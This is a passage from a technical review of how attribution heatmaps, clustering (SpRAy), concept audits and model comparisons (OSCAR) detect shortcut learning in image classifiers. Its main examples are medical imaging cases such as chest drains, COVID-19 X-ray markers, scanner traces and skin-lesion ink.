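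In the ox audit, some relevant units matched no label. The researchers inspected them and found units for "Indian person", "palm tree" and "watermark", which all tend to appear with oxen in the training pictures. They then generated pictures that contained these or similar features but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" scores on them with its scores on real pictures of oxen. When the generated pictures contained a single feature, the AUC for separating the two sets was above 0.98, so the network rarely scored them as high as real oxen. When they combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them.

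Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 more ImageNet classes and found that the network used spurious or background features for every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". A developer could not fix all of these features, and the ox test suggests that many would do little harm on their own. Developers therefore need to test how the relevant units affect the output, as they do with SpRAy's clusters.

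Medicine has explicit rules that an auditor can use as the list of valid concepts. Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution). Dreyer and colleagues used it to audit a VGG-16 network that separates melanomas from other skin lesions, and report finding and correcting flaws in the network.

### From a few medical images to all the affected ones

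Correcting a model usually requires knowing which images contain the confounder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues needed a radiologist to go through the test X-rays and label the chest drains. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Frederik Pahde and colleagues automate much of this work. They start from a few images with a known artefact, such as band-aids, and find the direction h in a layer's activations that represents it. They then give every image x in the dataset a bias score:

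s = hᵀa(x)

Here a(x) is the list of the layer's activations for the image. The score is high when the activations point strongly in the artefact's direction. A person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels and fits h again. After a few rounds, the person has labelled most of the affected images without looking at the whole dataset.

LRP can also start from the bias score instead of the class score. This produces a heatmap of the artefact, which a program can turn into a mask. Pahde and colleagues show such masks for rulers and band-aids beside skin lesions and for pacemakers in chest X-rays.

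They applied the full procedure to four tasks: detecting melanomas, abnormalities of the digestive tract, enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, and heart disease in electrocardiograms. They report identifying and reducing both natural and planted shortcuts in all four. But some artefacts are hard to correct this way. A slight colour shift from a different scanner can't be masked because it isn't confined to one part of the image. An internal feature for colours that suggest melanoma may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone, so correcting for one could harm the other.

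The method also needs a few initial examples. A program can search for directions without labels by breaking the activations down into recurring components, but Pahde and colleagues caution that the artefact may not correspond to any of them, and a person has to inspect the components to find out.

### Comparing the audited model with two others

All these methods examine one model at a time, so the auditor has no clean model to compare it with. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, supply the comparison with a method called OSCAR. It requires three models, which in their chest X-ray experiment were:

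- the audited model, which detects pleural effusion and learned from 10,000 X-rays in which nearly all the patients with effusion were women and nearly all the others were men
- the attribute model, which predicts the patient's sex
- the balanced model, which detects effusion but learned from equal numbers of women and men with and without it

If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, it should rely on the same regions of the X-ray as the attribute model. But the two could also overlap for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, for example because neither uses the black edges of the image. The balanced model shows how much overlap to expect without the shortcut.

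OSCAR divides each image into regions, such as the cells of a 16 by 16 grid, and ranks them by their average attribution. Ranking removes differences in scale between the models' heatmaps. The median rank of each region across all test images gives one profile per model. The program predicts the audited model's profile from the balanced model's profile with a straight line and keeps the residuals, the part the line does not explain. It does the same for the attribute model and then correlates the two sets of residuals. The result is the partial correlation, which is equivalent to

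ρ = (r_TA − r_TB r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

where r is the ordinary correlation between two profiles and T, A and B stand for the audited, attribute and balanced models. Suppose the balanced model's profile correlates at 0.6 with the audited model's and at 0.5 with the attribute model's. A correlation of 0.3 between the audited and attribute models is then exactly what their resemblance to the balanced model would produce, and ρ is 0. If their correlation is 0.8 instead, ρ is about 0.72.

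To test whether such a correlation could arise by chance, the program shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled profiles give one at least as strong. This test can overstate significance because neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks. Shuffling destroys that pattern, so smooth profiles may match by chance more often than shuffled ones do.

The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92 for the chest X-ray models, depending on the network and how the image was divided. It was 0.89 for a model that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where the attribute was again sex, and between 0.85 and 0.97 for models that classify hair colour in photographs of faces, where the attribute was gender. In each case the researchers had deliberately made the training data extremely skewed.

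The results with less skewed data are more informative. As the researchers added more men with effusion and women without it, the partial correlation for chest X-rays moved towards zero, and accuracy for the worst-served group rose. Yet a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the network's internal features about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.92 for the most skewed data and 0.91 for balanced data. Brown and colleagues had found the same with shortcut testing.

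Achara and colleagues also calculated how much each region adds to the partial correlation, then reduced the weight of the suspicious regions inside the network. On photographs of faces, this raised one network's accuracy for its worst-served group from 21% to 75%, while maps with the regions moved elsewhere left it at 21% on average. This is good evidence that the map had located the shortcut. On chest X-rays, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in another. Signs of sex, such as the shadow of breast tissue, cover much of a chest X-ray, and effusion does not appear in one fixed place, so the two can overlap, and a method that ranks regions cannot easily separate them.

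### Grouping images by shortcut pattern

OSCAR's profile is a median over the whole dataset, so it can hide a shortcut that appears in only some images or whose location varies between images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute the comparison for each image. One map shows the regions that support agreement with the attribute model after removing what the balanced model explains. The other map reverses the roles of the two models, and they treat it as evidence for the real task. They join the two maps and cluster the images into eight groups, usually with non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets one image belong partly to several groups.

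In chest X-rays, the groups' shortcut maps were brightest around the breast shadow and below the lungs, and their task maps were brightest over the lungs. Some groups also had far more errors than others. To test whether group membership predicts errors, the researchers calculated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The table gives the share of errors in the riskiest fifth, first for a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, and then for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. A random fifth would contain about 20% of the errors.

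| Task and planted confounder | Groups | Low agreement with balanced model | High agreement with attribute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, gender | 59% / 64% | 64% / 65% | 35% / 37% |
| Effusion, sex | 40% / 57% | 43% / 61% | 25% / 28% |
| Bird type, background | 74% / 48% | 80% / 46% | 37% / 30% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital | 46% / 43% | 54% / 55% | 20% / 17% |
| Melanoma, source collection | 32% / 40% | 35% / 44% | 19% / 21% |

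The groups beat random selection every time, but a simpler score, low agreement with the balanced model, did better in nine of the ten cases. High agreement with the attribute model predicted errors only weakly, and no better than chance for tumours and melanomas. The groups therefore seem to predict errors mainly by showing where the model has stopped using the right evidence, and much less by showing where it uses the shortcut.

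Part of this result may be automatic because each heatmap explains the answer its own model gave. When the audited model is wrong and the balanced model is right, the two heatmaps explain different answers and will tend to differ. An auditor could find many of those images by comparing the two models' answers directly. The choice of images was also unstable, with only 26% to 53% of the images in the riskiest fifth staying the same when the researchers retrained the models.

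They next masked an eighth of each image to test whether the highlighted regions mattered. Masking each group's task regions lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 26.5 percentage points. Masking the shortcut regions changed it much less, from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 1.3. Removing the shortcut should have narrowed the gap between the groups of images with the highest and lowest accuracy. The gap narrowed in only three of the ten cases, including both chest X-ray models, where it shrank by 5.9 and 7.3 points. It widened in the other seven, by as much as 9.7 points for one of the tumour models.

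Masking is a crude test, because grey patches are unlike the images the network was trained on and a small mask cannot remove a background or a hospital's staining style. Achara and colleagues got better results by weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions inside the network. This narrowed the average gap in all ten cases, including by 12.8 points for the chest X-ray transformer, but in three cases the change was smaller than the variation between training runs. For tumours and melanomas, weakening the shortcut regions alone did not reliably help, so most of the improvement came from strengthening the task regions.

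### Wrong labels and unnamed attributes

Concept labels can mislead an auditor who takes them at face value. SemanticLens uses a second model, which may have its own gaps and shortcuts, to pick the best match from a list that a person wrote. Dreyer and colleagues describe unit 179 of one layer as a long-fur detector and conclude that it responds to long-furred animals on green grass. An auditor who saw only the label "long fur" would approve a unit that partly depends on the background. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the same layer and number for the "Indian person" unit. Either one of the numbers is a mistake or the unit responds to both concepts. Units with several meanings are common, particularly in older networks such as VGG-16. Some researchers break them down into sparse features, an approach now widely used on language models.

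Comparison models take more work, because someone must name the suspected attribute, label the images with it and collect enough of each combination to train a balanced model. A developer with those labels can already compare accuracy across the groups, which is how Achara and colleagues established that their audited models had a problem. OSCAR also locates the shortcut, which helps with diagnosis and repair. The developer could also deploy the balanced model, unless balancing meant discarding too much of the data.

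Because the auditor must name the attribute, the method also can't search for unknown ones. Achara and colleagues suggest using slice discovery to propose candidate attributes and then testing them one at a time, but the comparison can be falsely reassuring until someone proposes the right one. Suppose an auditor tests a model that diagnoses collapsed lungs, with sex as the suspected attribute, and both the audited model and the balanced model rely on chest drains. Balancing the data by sex doesn't break the link between drains and the diagnosis. The method would count the drains as evidence for the real task, because both models rely on them and the attribute model is unlikely to.

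## Can clustering find a strategy that nobody has named?

The best evidence so far that clustering can find an unnamed strategy comes from the aeroplane pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not know that the classifier relied on the padding around these pictures until SpRAy put the affected heatmaps in a small cluster. But one success does not show how often the method works. To measure that, researchers have to start with known shortcuts, run SpRAy, and count how many of the affected images it separates from the rest.

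Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender did this in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026. Their main aim was to compare five ways of correcting a model that relies on a shortcut. Four need labels showing which images contain the confounder, and Delzer and Bender wanted to know whether SpRAy could supply them. They helped develop the fifth method and present the fact that it doesn't need these labels as an advantage, so they had a stake in an alternative to SpRAy.

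### Five datasets with a known confounder

They trained ResNet-18 networks, a small standard type, to sort images into two classes.

| Dataset | Task | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small red square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the celebrity smiling? | Opacity of a watermark that the researchers added |
| CelebA Blond | Is the celebrity blond? | Gender |
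| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four datasets, the researchers built two versions with 1,000 images, 500 in each class. In the symmetric version, all but ten images (2%) in each class follow the confounder's pattern. For example, 490 of the 500 smiling faces have a bold watermark, and 490 of the 500 other faces have a faint one. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly divided and the other has ten exceptions. The researchers used Follicles, a real collection of 1,507 images, unchanged.

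The networks learned the shortcuts. On symmetric Squares, the network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but only 51.1% of a test set in which bright and dark backgrounds were equally common in both classes. With the watermark, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 51.3%. The networks for hair colour relied less on their shortcut, gender. In the symmetric version, accuracy averaged over the four combinations of hair colour and gender was still 72.7%.

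### How many exceptions SpRAy separated

Delzer and Bender computed relevance scores at layers inside the networks and applied spectral clustering. They mapped the results with t-SNE and UMAP, a similar technique, then outlined the clusters by hand in ViRelAy. The table compares the images they flagged as exceptions with the actual exceptions. Cells with two entries show one for each class.

| Dataset and version | Real exceptions | Flagged | Flagged images that were right |
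|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 / 10 | 10 / 11 | 100% / 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 10 / 10 | 30 / 12 | 20% / 58% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | No usable labels | – |
| Blond, symmetric | 10 / 10 | No usable labels | – |
| Blond, asymmetric | 10 | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 10 / 10 | No usable labels / 11 | – / 73% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 82% |
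| Follicles | 125 / 114 | 92 / 145 | 76% / 63% |

The labels for the 490 ordinary images in a class were always more than 99% correct, but this means little because labeling every image in the class ordinary would be 98% correct.

SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the confounder was plain background brightness, but it did much worse with the watermark. It flagged 30 of the faces that were not smiling. These included only 6 of the 10 that had a bold watermark, and the other 24 were false alarms. This surprised Delzer and Bender, because the original demonstration of SpRAy used a watermark. Some of the false alarms may have been near misses, since opacity varied continuously and the researchers counted a watermark as bold if it was more than half opaque. When gender was the confounder, they obtained no usable labels.

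The small number of exceptions explains only part of this. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, SpRAy separated nine of the ten exceptions in one class. In the other class, where each hospital supplied half the images, the labels were right only about two thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. The colour difference is simple but often subtle, and the network may also have relied on it less in that class.

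Imprecise labels could still help repair a model. One correction removed the confounder's direction from the network's activations, as Anders and colleagues had done against band-aids, but added further training. On symmetric Smiling, it raised average accuracy over the four groups from 51.3% to 65.9% with the true labels and to 64.6% with SpRAy's. Imprecise labels reduced the benefit more for another method, which penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction. It reached 68.7% with the true labels but 57.0% with SpRAy's. Differences of a few points may be chance, because the researchers chose among the corrected models using validation sets with only two exceptions per affected class.

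Delzer and Bender chose these hard conditions to imitate medical projects with little data. In a class of 50,000 images, 2% would be 1,000 images, and a pattern among them would be much easier to see. The study is therefore a strong warning about small datasets but weaker evidence about large ones. It also used only one type of network and considered one confounder at a time.

### Why a person had to draw the clusters

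Delzer and Bender also tried four automatic clustering techniques. Only DBSCAN, which identifies dense regions, produced usable labels, and it did so only occasionally. They suggest that the techniques failed because the groups differed so much in size.

A small calculation shows how this can happen with k-means, which tries to minimise the total squared distance between points and the centres of their clusters. Suppose that 490 heatmaps lie evenly along a line from 0 to 4 and the ten exceptions all lie at 6. Putting the exceptions in one cluster and the other 490 in a second gives a total of about 653, nearly all of it from the spread of the large group. Cutting the large group in half at 2 and grouping the exceptions with the upper half gives only about 250. The wrong split therefore scores better, although a person looking at the points would see the ten exceptions at once.

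Spectral clustering can also fail before k-means begins. Nadler and Galun, in *Fundamental Limitations of Spectral Clustering*, explain this with a random walk that moves between similar data points. The leading eigenvectors describe the slowest stages of the walk's spread through the data. Moving from one cluster to another is usually slow, so an eigenvector marks the boundary between them. But crossing a large, loose cluster can be even slower, and then the leading eigenvectors describe differences within that cluster instead.

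They demonstrated this with one large cloud of points and two small ones. The second eigenvector separated the large cloud from the small ones. The third and fourth described only variation inside the large cloud, and only the fifth separated the small clouds from each other. Running k-means on five eigenvectors still gave unsatisfactory results. In an audit, the large cloud would correspond to the ordinary images of a class. If those images vary a lot, a handful of exceptions might show up only in an eigenvector that the auditor never examines.

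A person who outlines clusters on a map avoids some of these problems but has to choose which map to use. The most important choice for Delzer and Bender was the layer that supplied the relevance scores. On symmetric Squares, bright and dark backgrounds formed two clear groups at layer 6, but at layer 12, near the output, the large group broke into fragments. The network apparently represents brightness, a simple feature, most distinctly in its earlier layers. For the other datasets, layers near the output usually worked best, but finding the right one took a lot of trial and error.

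The researchers also had to choose the number of eigenvectors, the attribution settings and the map settings. UMAP usually separated groups more sharply than t-SNE, but it tended to split the ordinary images into several separate clusters, which could mislead someone who does not know how many strategies to expect. Heatmaps that made sense to a person did not necessarily produce useful clusters on the CelebA faces, and rather poor heatmaps worked very well on Squares. Good clustering seems to depend on heatmaps being consistent within a group and different between groups.

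Delzer and Bender could recognise a good map because they knew what it was supposed to show. They doubt that someone who did not know what the confounder was, or even that one existed, could have repeated their successes. Their figures are therefore closer to the best result an auditor could get on these datasets than to a typical one.

### Shortcuts that nobody had planted

The same study contains evidence in SpRAy's favour. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped together a few images partly covered by a black bar. In the symmetric version, these images all came from one hospital and, by chance, showed healthy tissue, so the bar predicted the class. On the hair-colour dataset, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender, which suggests that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in that sample.

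Delzer and Bender treat these patterns as distractions because they wanted labels for the confounders they had chosen. But an audit should report such patterns to a developer who wants to know what else a model might be using. The researchers had not named either feature beforehand, and they did not test whether the networks relied on the bars or the backgrounds, so both are only suspected shortcuts.

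The black bars also stood out so much that they kept the researchers from identifying the colour cast in the healthy class. The network's accuracy fell from 99.0% on validation images to 55.3% on a test set that balanced the two hospitals, so the colour cast mattered far more than a few bars could have. An auditor who removed only the images with bars would have left the main shortcut in place.

Delzer and Bender know of no broadly usable way to label the groups except by hand. *UNBOX* (2026) may offer an alternative that needs only a classifier's output probabilities. It produces words for the features that influence each class and ranks them by how often they come up. In a test on the waterbird photographs, the researchers used these words to sort the images into groups and retrained a classifier to do well on all of them. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, which is competitive with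 methods that need access to the data or the model's internals. But water and forest are easy to name, and the result does not show that the method could describe something like the texture a scanner leaves in an image.

### How an audit can miss a shortcut

SpRAy's failures have several causes, and some of them would remain with more data or better settings.

If the shortcut is present in every image of a class, the heatmaps all look alike and there may be no second cluster, as nearly happened with the boats. An auditor who opens the one large cluster can still see the shortcut. But an auditor with a thousand classes may start with those that rank highest on the score τ and never get to this class.

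A shortcut spread over the whole image can leave a heatmap with nothing bright enough to notice, because LRP divides a fixed total among the pixels. Suppose a shortcut accounts for 4 points of a network's output. If it is a tag of 100 pixels, each pixel gets 0.04 on average. If it is a colour cast over an image of 128 by 128 pixels, each gets about 0.0002. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, say that attribution can miss a model's sensitivity to colour profile or to an object's scale or position, and that it cannot highlight the absence of a feature. For example, if a classifier takes a missing tag as evidence against "horse", an untagged picture has no tag for the heatmap to mark.

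Auditing the network's internal features can help here. The background in Squares also fills most of the image, but SpRAy separated bright from dark backgrounds almost perfectly when it used scores from layer 6.

Bender and colleagues propose a different correction, which needs no labels. A program changes an image just enough to reverse the model's answer, and a person judges whether the change affected the feature that should matter. If a slightly bolder watermark turns "not smiling" into "smiling", the person can see the shortcut without having suspected watermarks beforehand. The program then adds such images to the training data with the correct label. Delzer and Bender tested this method on the hair-colour networks, where SpRAy had given them nothing usable, and had a second network, trained on balanced data, judge the changes instead of a person. Average accuracy over the four groups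 rose from 72.7% to 79.1% in the symmetric version and from 76.2% to 87.2% in the asymmetric one. The method did not help on asymmetric Camelyon17, and the researchers could not work out why.

A shortcut can also lie in the same place as the true evidence. A follicle's stage depends on its layers of cells, but a network that relies on the follicle's size instead may produce a heatmap that highlights the same region. Delzer and Bender point out that the network's internal layers can still separate such features if different units respond to them. This worked only partly on the follicles, where the share of correct labels ranged from 63% to 97% across groups.

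Some confounders vary by degree, like the opacity of the watermark, so there may be no gap between two kinds of heatmap. Suppose that ten heatmaps form a chain, from one with a faint corner to one with a very bright corner, and each has links only to its neighbours in the chain. The eigenvalues of the normalised graph Laplacian then begin

0, 0.06, 0.23, 0.50, 0.83, 1.17

The eigenvalues rise gradually, with no jump after the second to suggest two clusters, although the heatmaps at the two ends are very different. Even a few intermediate cases can matter. *The SpectACl of Nonconvex Clustering* (2019) warns that spectral clustering may merge two dense groups if a narrow bridge of points connects them. But clustering can still find a strategy when variation is gradual, as it did in Squares, where background brightness also varied continuously.

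A strategy can also be too rare to form its own cluster. Each heatmap links to k neighbours, and a cluster can stand apart only if it has more than k heatmaps. Under the rule that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, k is about 6 for a class of 500 images, so ten exceptions are only just enough to form a separate group. With ten times as many images, there would be 100 exceptions, but k would rise only to about 9. More data would therefore solve this problem, but the leading eigenvectors could still describe variation among the ordinary images rather than separate out the exceptions.

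Rare images may also have less consistent heatmaps. On symmetric Squares, the network correctly classified every exception in its training data but only 1.8% of the worst group in the test set. It had apparently memorised the training exceptions individually, and memorised images need not share a strategy.

No audit can show a strategy that none of its images trigger. If the audit data contain no tagged pictures, no heatmap will highlight a tag, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps of images without the signal would not alert an auditor. Methods that group errors have the same limit. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), which groups wrong predictions by the training examples that influenced them, states that the validation set must include the kind of error the user wants to find. An attribution audit can at least include the training images, which must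 contain the confounder if the model learned it from them. But clustering those images will not reveal how the model responds to something new at a hospital or on a road.

### What the reviewer accepts

Even when the affected images form a clear cluster, a reviewer without expert knowledge may approve the model. Anders and colleagues note that this judgment often requires such knowledge. For example, about 80% of the growing follicles in the dataset are large and 83% of the early ones are small, so a reviewer who didn't know that the number of cell layers defines the stage might think it sensible for the network to use follicle size.

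The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) warns that human annotators may miss spurious correlations in low-level patterns that people cannot perceive. It lists automated detection as an unsolved research problem.

No one has measured how often reviewers misjudge clusters of heatmaps. The nearest evidence is a study by Johnson and colleagues, in which people described slices of an object detector's errors. The study counted a description as right if the detector's accuracy on new images that fitted the description was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51% were right. The share was 73% for groups from Domino, the better of the two grouping programs, 49% for groups from the other program, and 35% for random collections of errors.

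Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a group from either program were right 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions of those groups. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the programs select images that the model got wrong. If a detector finds most trains in snow but misses some, someone who sees only the misses may conclude that it cannot handle snow. Clustering heatmaps does not select for errors, so this bias may be weaker in an attribution audit. But a reviewer can still pick out a feature that many of the images share and the model ignores.

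Three people examined each group. Their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups from the two programs, and all different for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that several people could discuss the competing descriptions, and that software should retrieve images that might contradict a description instead of more images like the first ones. For example, a reviewer in the horse audit who suspected the tag could look for tagged pictures outside the suspicious cluster and check whether the tag was bright in those heatmaps too.

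## Would an audit have caught the medical failures in time?

An attribution audit would probably have exposed the arrows and left-right markers that misled the COVID-19 models, and perhaps the surgical ink and the chest drains. It would probably have missed most of the traces left by scanners and hospitals, and it would almost certainly have missed race. Much of this is inference, because nobody clustered heatmaps in any of the seven cases.

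An audit is more likely to catch a confounder that appears in the images the developers have, occupies a particular place in them, distinguishes some images from others, and is something a clinician would recognise as wrong. In the table, a plain "yes" or "no" comes from the studies, and "probably" marks an inference.

| Case and confounder | In the developers' images | In one place | Separates the images | Clinician would object |
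|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma: surgical ink | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Collapsed lung: chest drain | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| COVID-19: markers and arrows | Yes | Yes | Arrows probably | Probably |
| COVID-19: patient positioning | Yes | Partly | Probably not | Unclear |
| COVID-19: cue left after cleaning | Probably | Probably not | Unknown | No, the researchers could not tell |
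| Pneumonia: hospital | Yes | Only the metal token | Yes | Probably only to the token |
| Hip fracture: scanner and procedures | Yes | Probably not | Yes, by scanner | Probably not |
| Race | Yes | No | Unknown | Probably not |

### Ink and other marks on the skin

Winkler and colleagues suspected that ink was common on the melanomas in the manufacturer's training images. If so, the manufacturer already had the images it needed for an audit, since test images without ink would not have revealed the problem. Heatmaps of the marked moles suggested that the ink was influencing the model's predictions, and a dermatologist shown a group of these heatmaps would have had good reason to object.

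Highlighting on a patch of ink would still not have proved that the classifier relied on the ink. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps also marked hospital tags that the model ignored. To test that reliance, the manufacturer would have had to photograph moles with and without ink, as Winkler's team did, but the audit could have given it a reason to do so.

There is some direct evidence that heatmaps can reveal a skin-image shortcut. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) examined two skin-lesion models with an AUC of 0.85, and several heatmaps highlighted dark image corners. The researchers thought their small dataset had made such shortcuts more likely. The heatmaps of plasters and rulers from Anders and colleagues and from *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* are weaker evidence, because both teams started from objects they already knew about.

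### Chest drains

Most of the pneumothorax images came from patients already treated with a drain, so the largest group of heatmaps would have highlighted the drain. A radiologist who noticed that the model was using it would have understood the problem at once. But a drain ends in the space where the air collects, so a heatmap that highlights it could look as if the model had found the collapsed lung.

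*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers used slice discovery to find groups of chest X-rays on which a pneumothorax model did badly, and the share of images with chest drains in these groups differed from the average. They then tested whether drains explained why such models perform differently for men and women. The performance gap was statistically significant when drains were distributed as in the hospital's data, but not when the researchers balanced the data by drains. They concluded that the models' use of drains as a shortcut caused a large part of the gap.

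Grouping images therefore pointed to a real shortcut in data the researchers already held, and a controlled comparison supported this finding. However, earlier studies had identified drains as a possible shortcut, and the groups were based on the model's errors rather than heatmaps.

### Markers and arrows on COVID-19 X-rays

The COVID-19 models are the best case for an audit. Their developers had all the confounded images, and the heatmaps that DeGrave and colleagues made often highlighted the markers and arrows. The developers could have made the same heatmaps right after training, without any X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that such explanations should be required before clinical use.

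Clustering might have helped less than one would expect. SpRAy audits one class at a time, and every COVID-19 image in the training data came from the same collection. Arrows appeared in only some of the images, so those images could have formed their own cluster. But a feature shared by the whole collection, such as shoulder position, would not have separated the COVID-19 images from one another. An auditor would have had to notice it in the main cluster or compare the two classes' heatmaps.

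An explanation covering a whole class can reveal text on X-rays. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier designed to produce such an explanation for each diagnosis. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and it was clearly legible in the explanation for that diagnosis. It also appeared faintly in the explanation for oedema (excess fluid), perhaps because the two conditions often occur together. But the method requires a classifier designed to produce these explanations, so it could not have been used to audit the COVID-19 models that already existed.

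Recognising a wrong strategy is harder when the highlighted region is part of the body. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined heatmaps for correct COVID-19 predictions on X-rays from Leeds. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which the researchers regarded as clinically relevant. A finer gradient method also highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which an auditor using only Grad-CAM might have missed.

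DeGrave and colleagues treated the outline of the heart as a warning sign because radiologists do not routinely use it to assess COVID-19. So two research teams judged the same region in opposite ways. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns of an "illusion of interpretability", in which clinicians trust a heatmap because it matches their intuition.

### Scanner and hospital traces

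Zech and colleagues made heatmaps of their network for recognising hospitals, and the metal token stood out only after they had subtracted each image's average score. If an audit had shown the pneumonia model's developers heatmaps adjusted in this way, they might have cropped out the token and left other traces of the hospital in the images.

Grouping might have worked better than reading the heatmaps. About 9% of the pneumonia images from the two training hospitals, or some 1,350, came from the NIH, easily enough for a separate cluster. Zech and colleagues also found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation in a network's internal features than pneumonia did. Badgeley and colleagues found that the hip X-rays clustered by scanner, and within each scanner by side of the body. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which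 unprocessed brain scans differed most by hospital.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that clustering internal features faces a paradox because training encourages networks to ignore differences irrelevant to the task, such as how an image was taken. This argument is weaker for shortcuts. If one scanner takes most of the pictures of sick patients, its traces help the network predict the label, so training does not encourage the network to ignore them. SpRAy itself had mixed results in the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, separating one hospital's tissue images well in some classes but poorly or not at all in others.

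A cluster made up entirely of images from one scanner would not by itself show that a model was using the scanner to predict fractures. Badgeley and colleagues clustered features from a network trained on everyday photographs, so the clusters did not depend on anything a model had learned about fractures. A reviewer would need to know which scanner took each image and whether fractures were more common on some scanners, and then test whether the model used that difference.

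A developer with those records can get a warning without making heatmaps. Badgeley and colleagues predicted fractures from the hospital's records alone, including the scanner and the priority of the order, with an AUC of 0.89. An image-only model reached 0.78, and adding the image to the records did not improve the prediction. This comparison would have given the developers a strong reason to run the matching test that exposed the problem, though it does not prove that the image model used the scanner.

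Covering the relevant anatomy is another check that takes little effort. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) masked the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays. All their models trained on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, still did better than chance. The rest of the image therefore contains information that predicts the diagnosis, although a model that can see the lungs may not use it.

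The researchers in the second COVID-19 study could not interpret their Grad-CAM heatmaps, and clustering would only have put the same heatmaps into larger groups. An audit would be even less likely to catch a model using race, because radiologists do not see the features that reveal race in an image and so could not flag them.

### What outside data would have shown at the same stage

External validation exposed the failures of the pneumonia model and both sets of COVID-19 models, including the set whose heatmaps gave the researchers no useful information. It is a better test than an audit for confounders spread across the whole image. It would have been less useful for detecting reliance on chest drains, because hospitals everywhere use them. An audit of the original data had a better chance of catching that.

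The result of an external test can also depend on which hospital supplies the data. Zech and colleagues trained one network only on NIH images. Its AUC was 0.750 on new NIH images, 0.725 in Indiana and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The difference between the NIH and Indiana was not statistically significant, so a developer who had tested the network only in Indiana, where there were few pneumonia cases, might have concluded that it worked equally well elsewhere. Likewise, the network trained only on Mount Sinai images did significantly worse at the NIH but not in Indiana.

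Outside data are still needed even when all the training images come from one region. DeGrave and colleagues also trained COVID-19 models on the Spanish collections, where the positive and negative images came from the same area. These models did well on new Spanish images but poorly on the collections from the first experiment.

When accuracy does fall, developers still have to find out why, as DeGrave and colleagues did with heatmaps and edited images. An audit could instead have raised the suspicion first, and tests on outside data could then have measured how much accuracy fell. The audit would have come earlier because it needed no new images, but a clean result would have been much less reassuring than good results from several hospitals.

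### An audit before clinical use

One hip fracture model went through external validation and an audit before any hospital used it. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested the model from Adelaide that had passed the matching test by Badgeley and colleagues. On 400 X-rays from Adelaide, its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists.

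On 81 X-rays from Stanford, the model's AUC was still 0.980. But at the alarm threshold chosen in Adelaide, it missed 10 of the 40 fractures, compared with 9 of 200 in Adelaide. Oakden-Rayner and her co-authors judged that this would make the model unusable at Stanford. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised the share of fractures detected to about 97%, but also produced 5 false alarms among the 41 hips without a fracture. Heatmaps would probably not have revealed this problem, because they show where the evidence is in an image, not whether scores run lower at another hospital.

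For the audit, the researchers listed ways the system could fail, compared its accuracy across groups of patients and types of fracture, and had a radiologist review every error using Grad-CAM. The model made ten errors on the 400 X-rays. Six of the X-rays showed abnormal bones or joints, for instance from Paget's disease, and the model got three of these wrong. It also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would have easily seen.

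The heatmaps suggested a reason for that miss. They tended to highlight the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, which radiologists also check, but rarely the outer edge, even when the break there was obvious. The model might therefore miss a fracture if the broken pieces happened to line up into a smooth inner curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that a single error cannot establish this.

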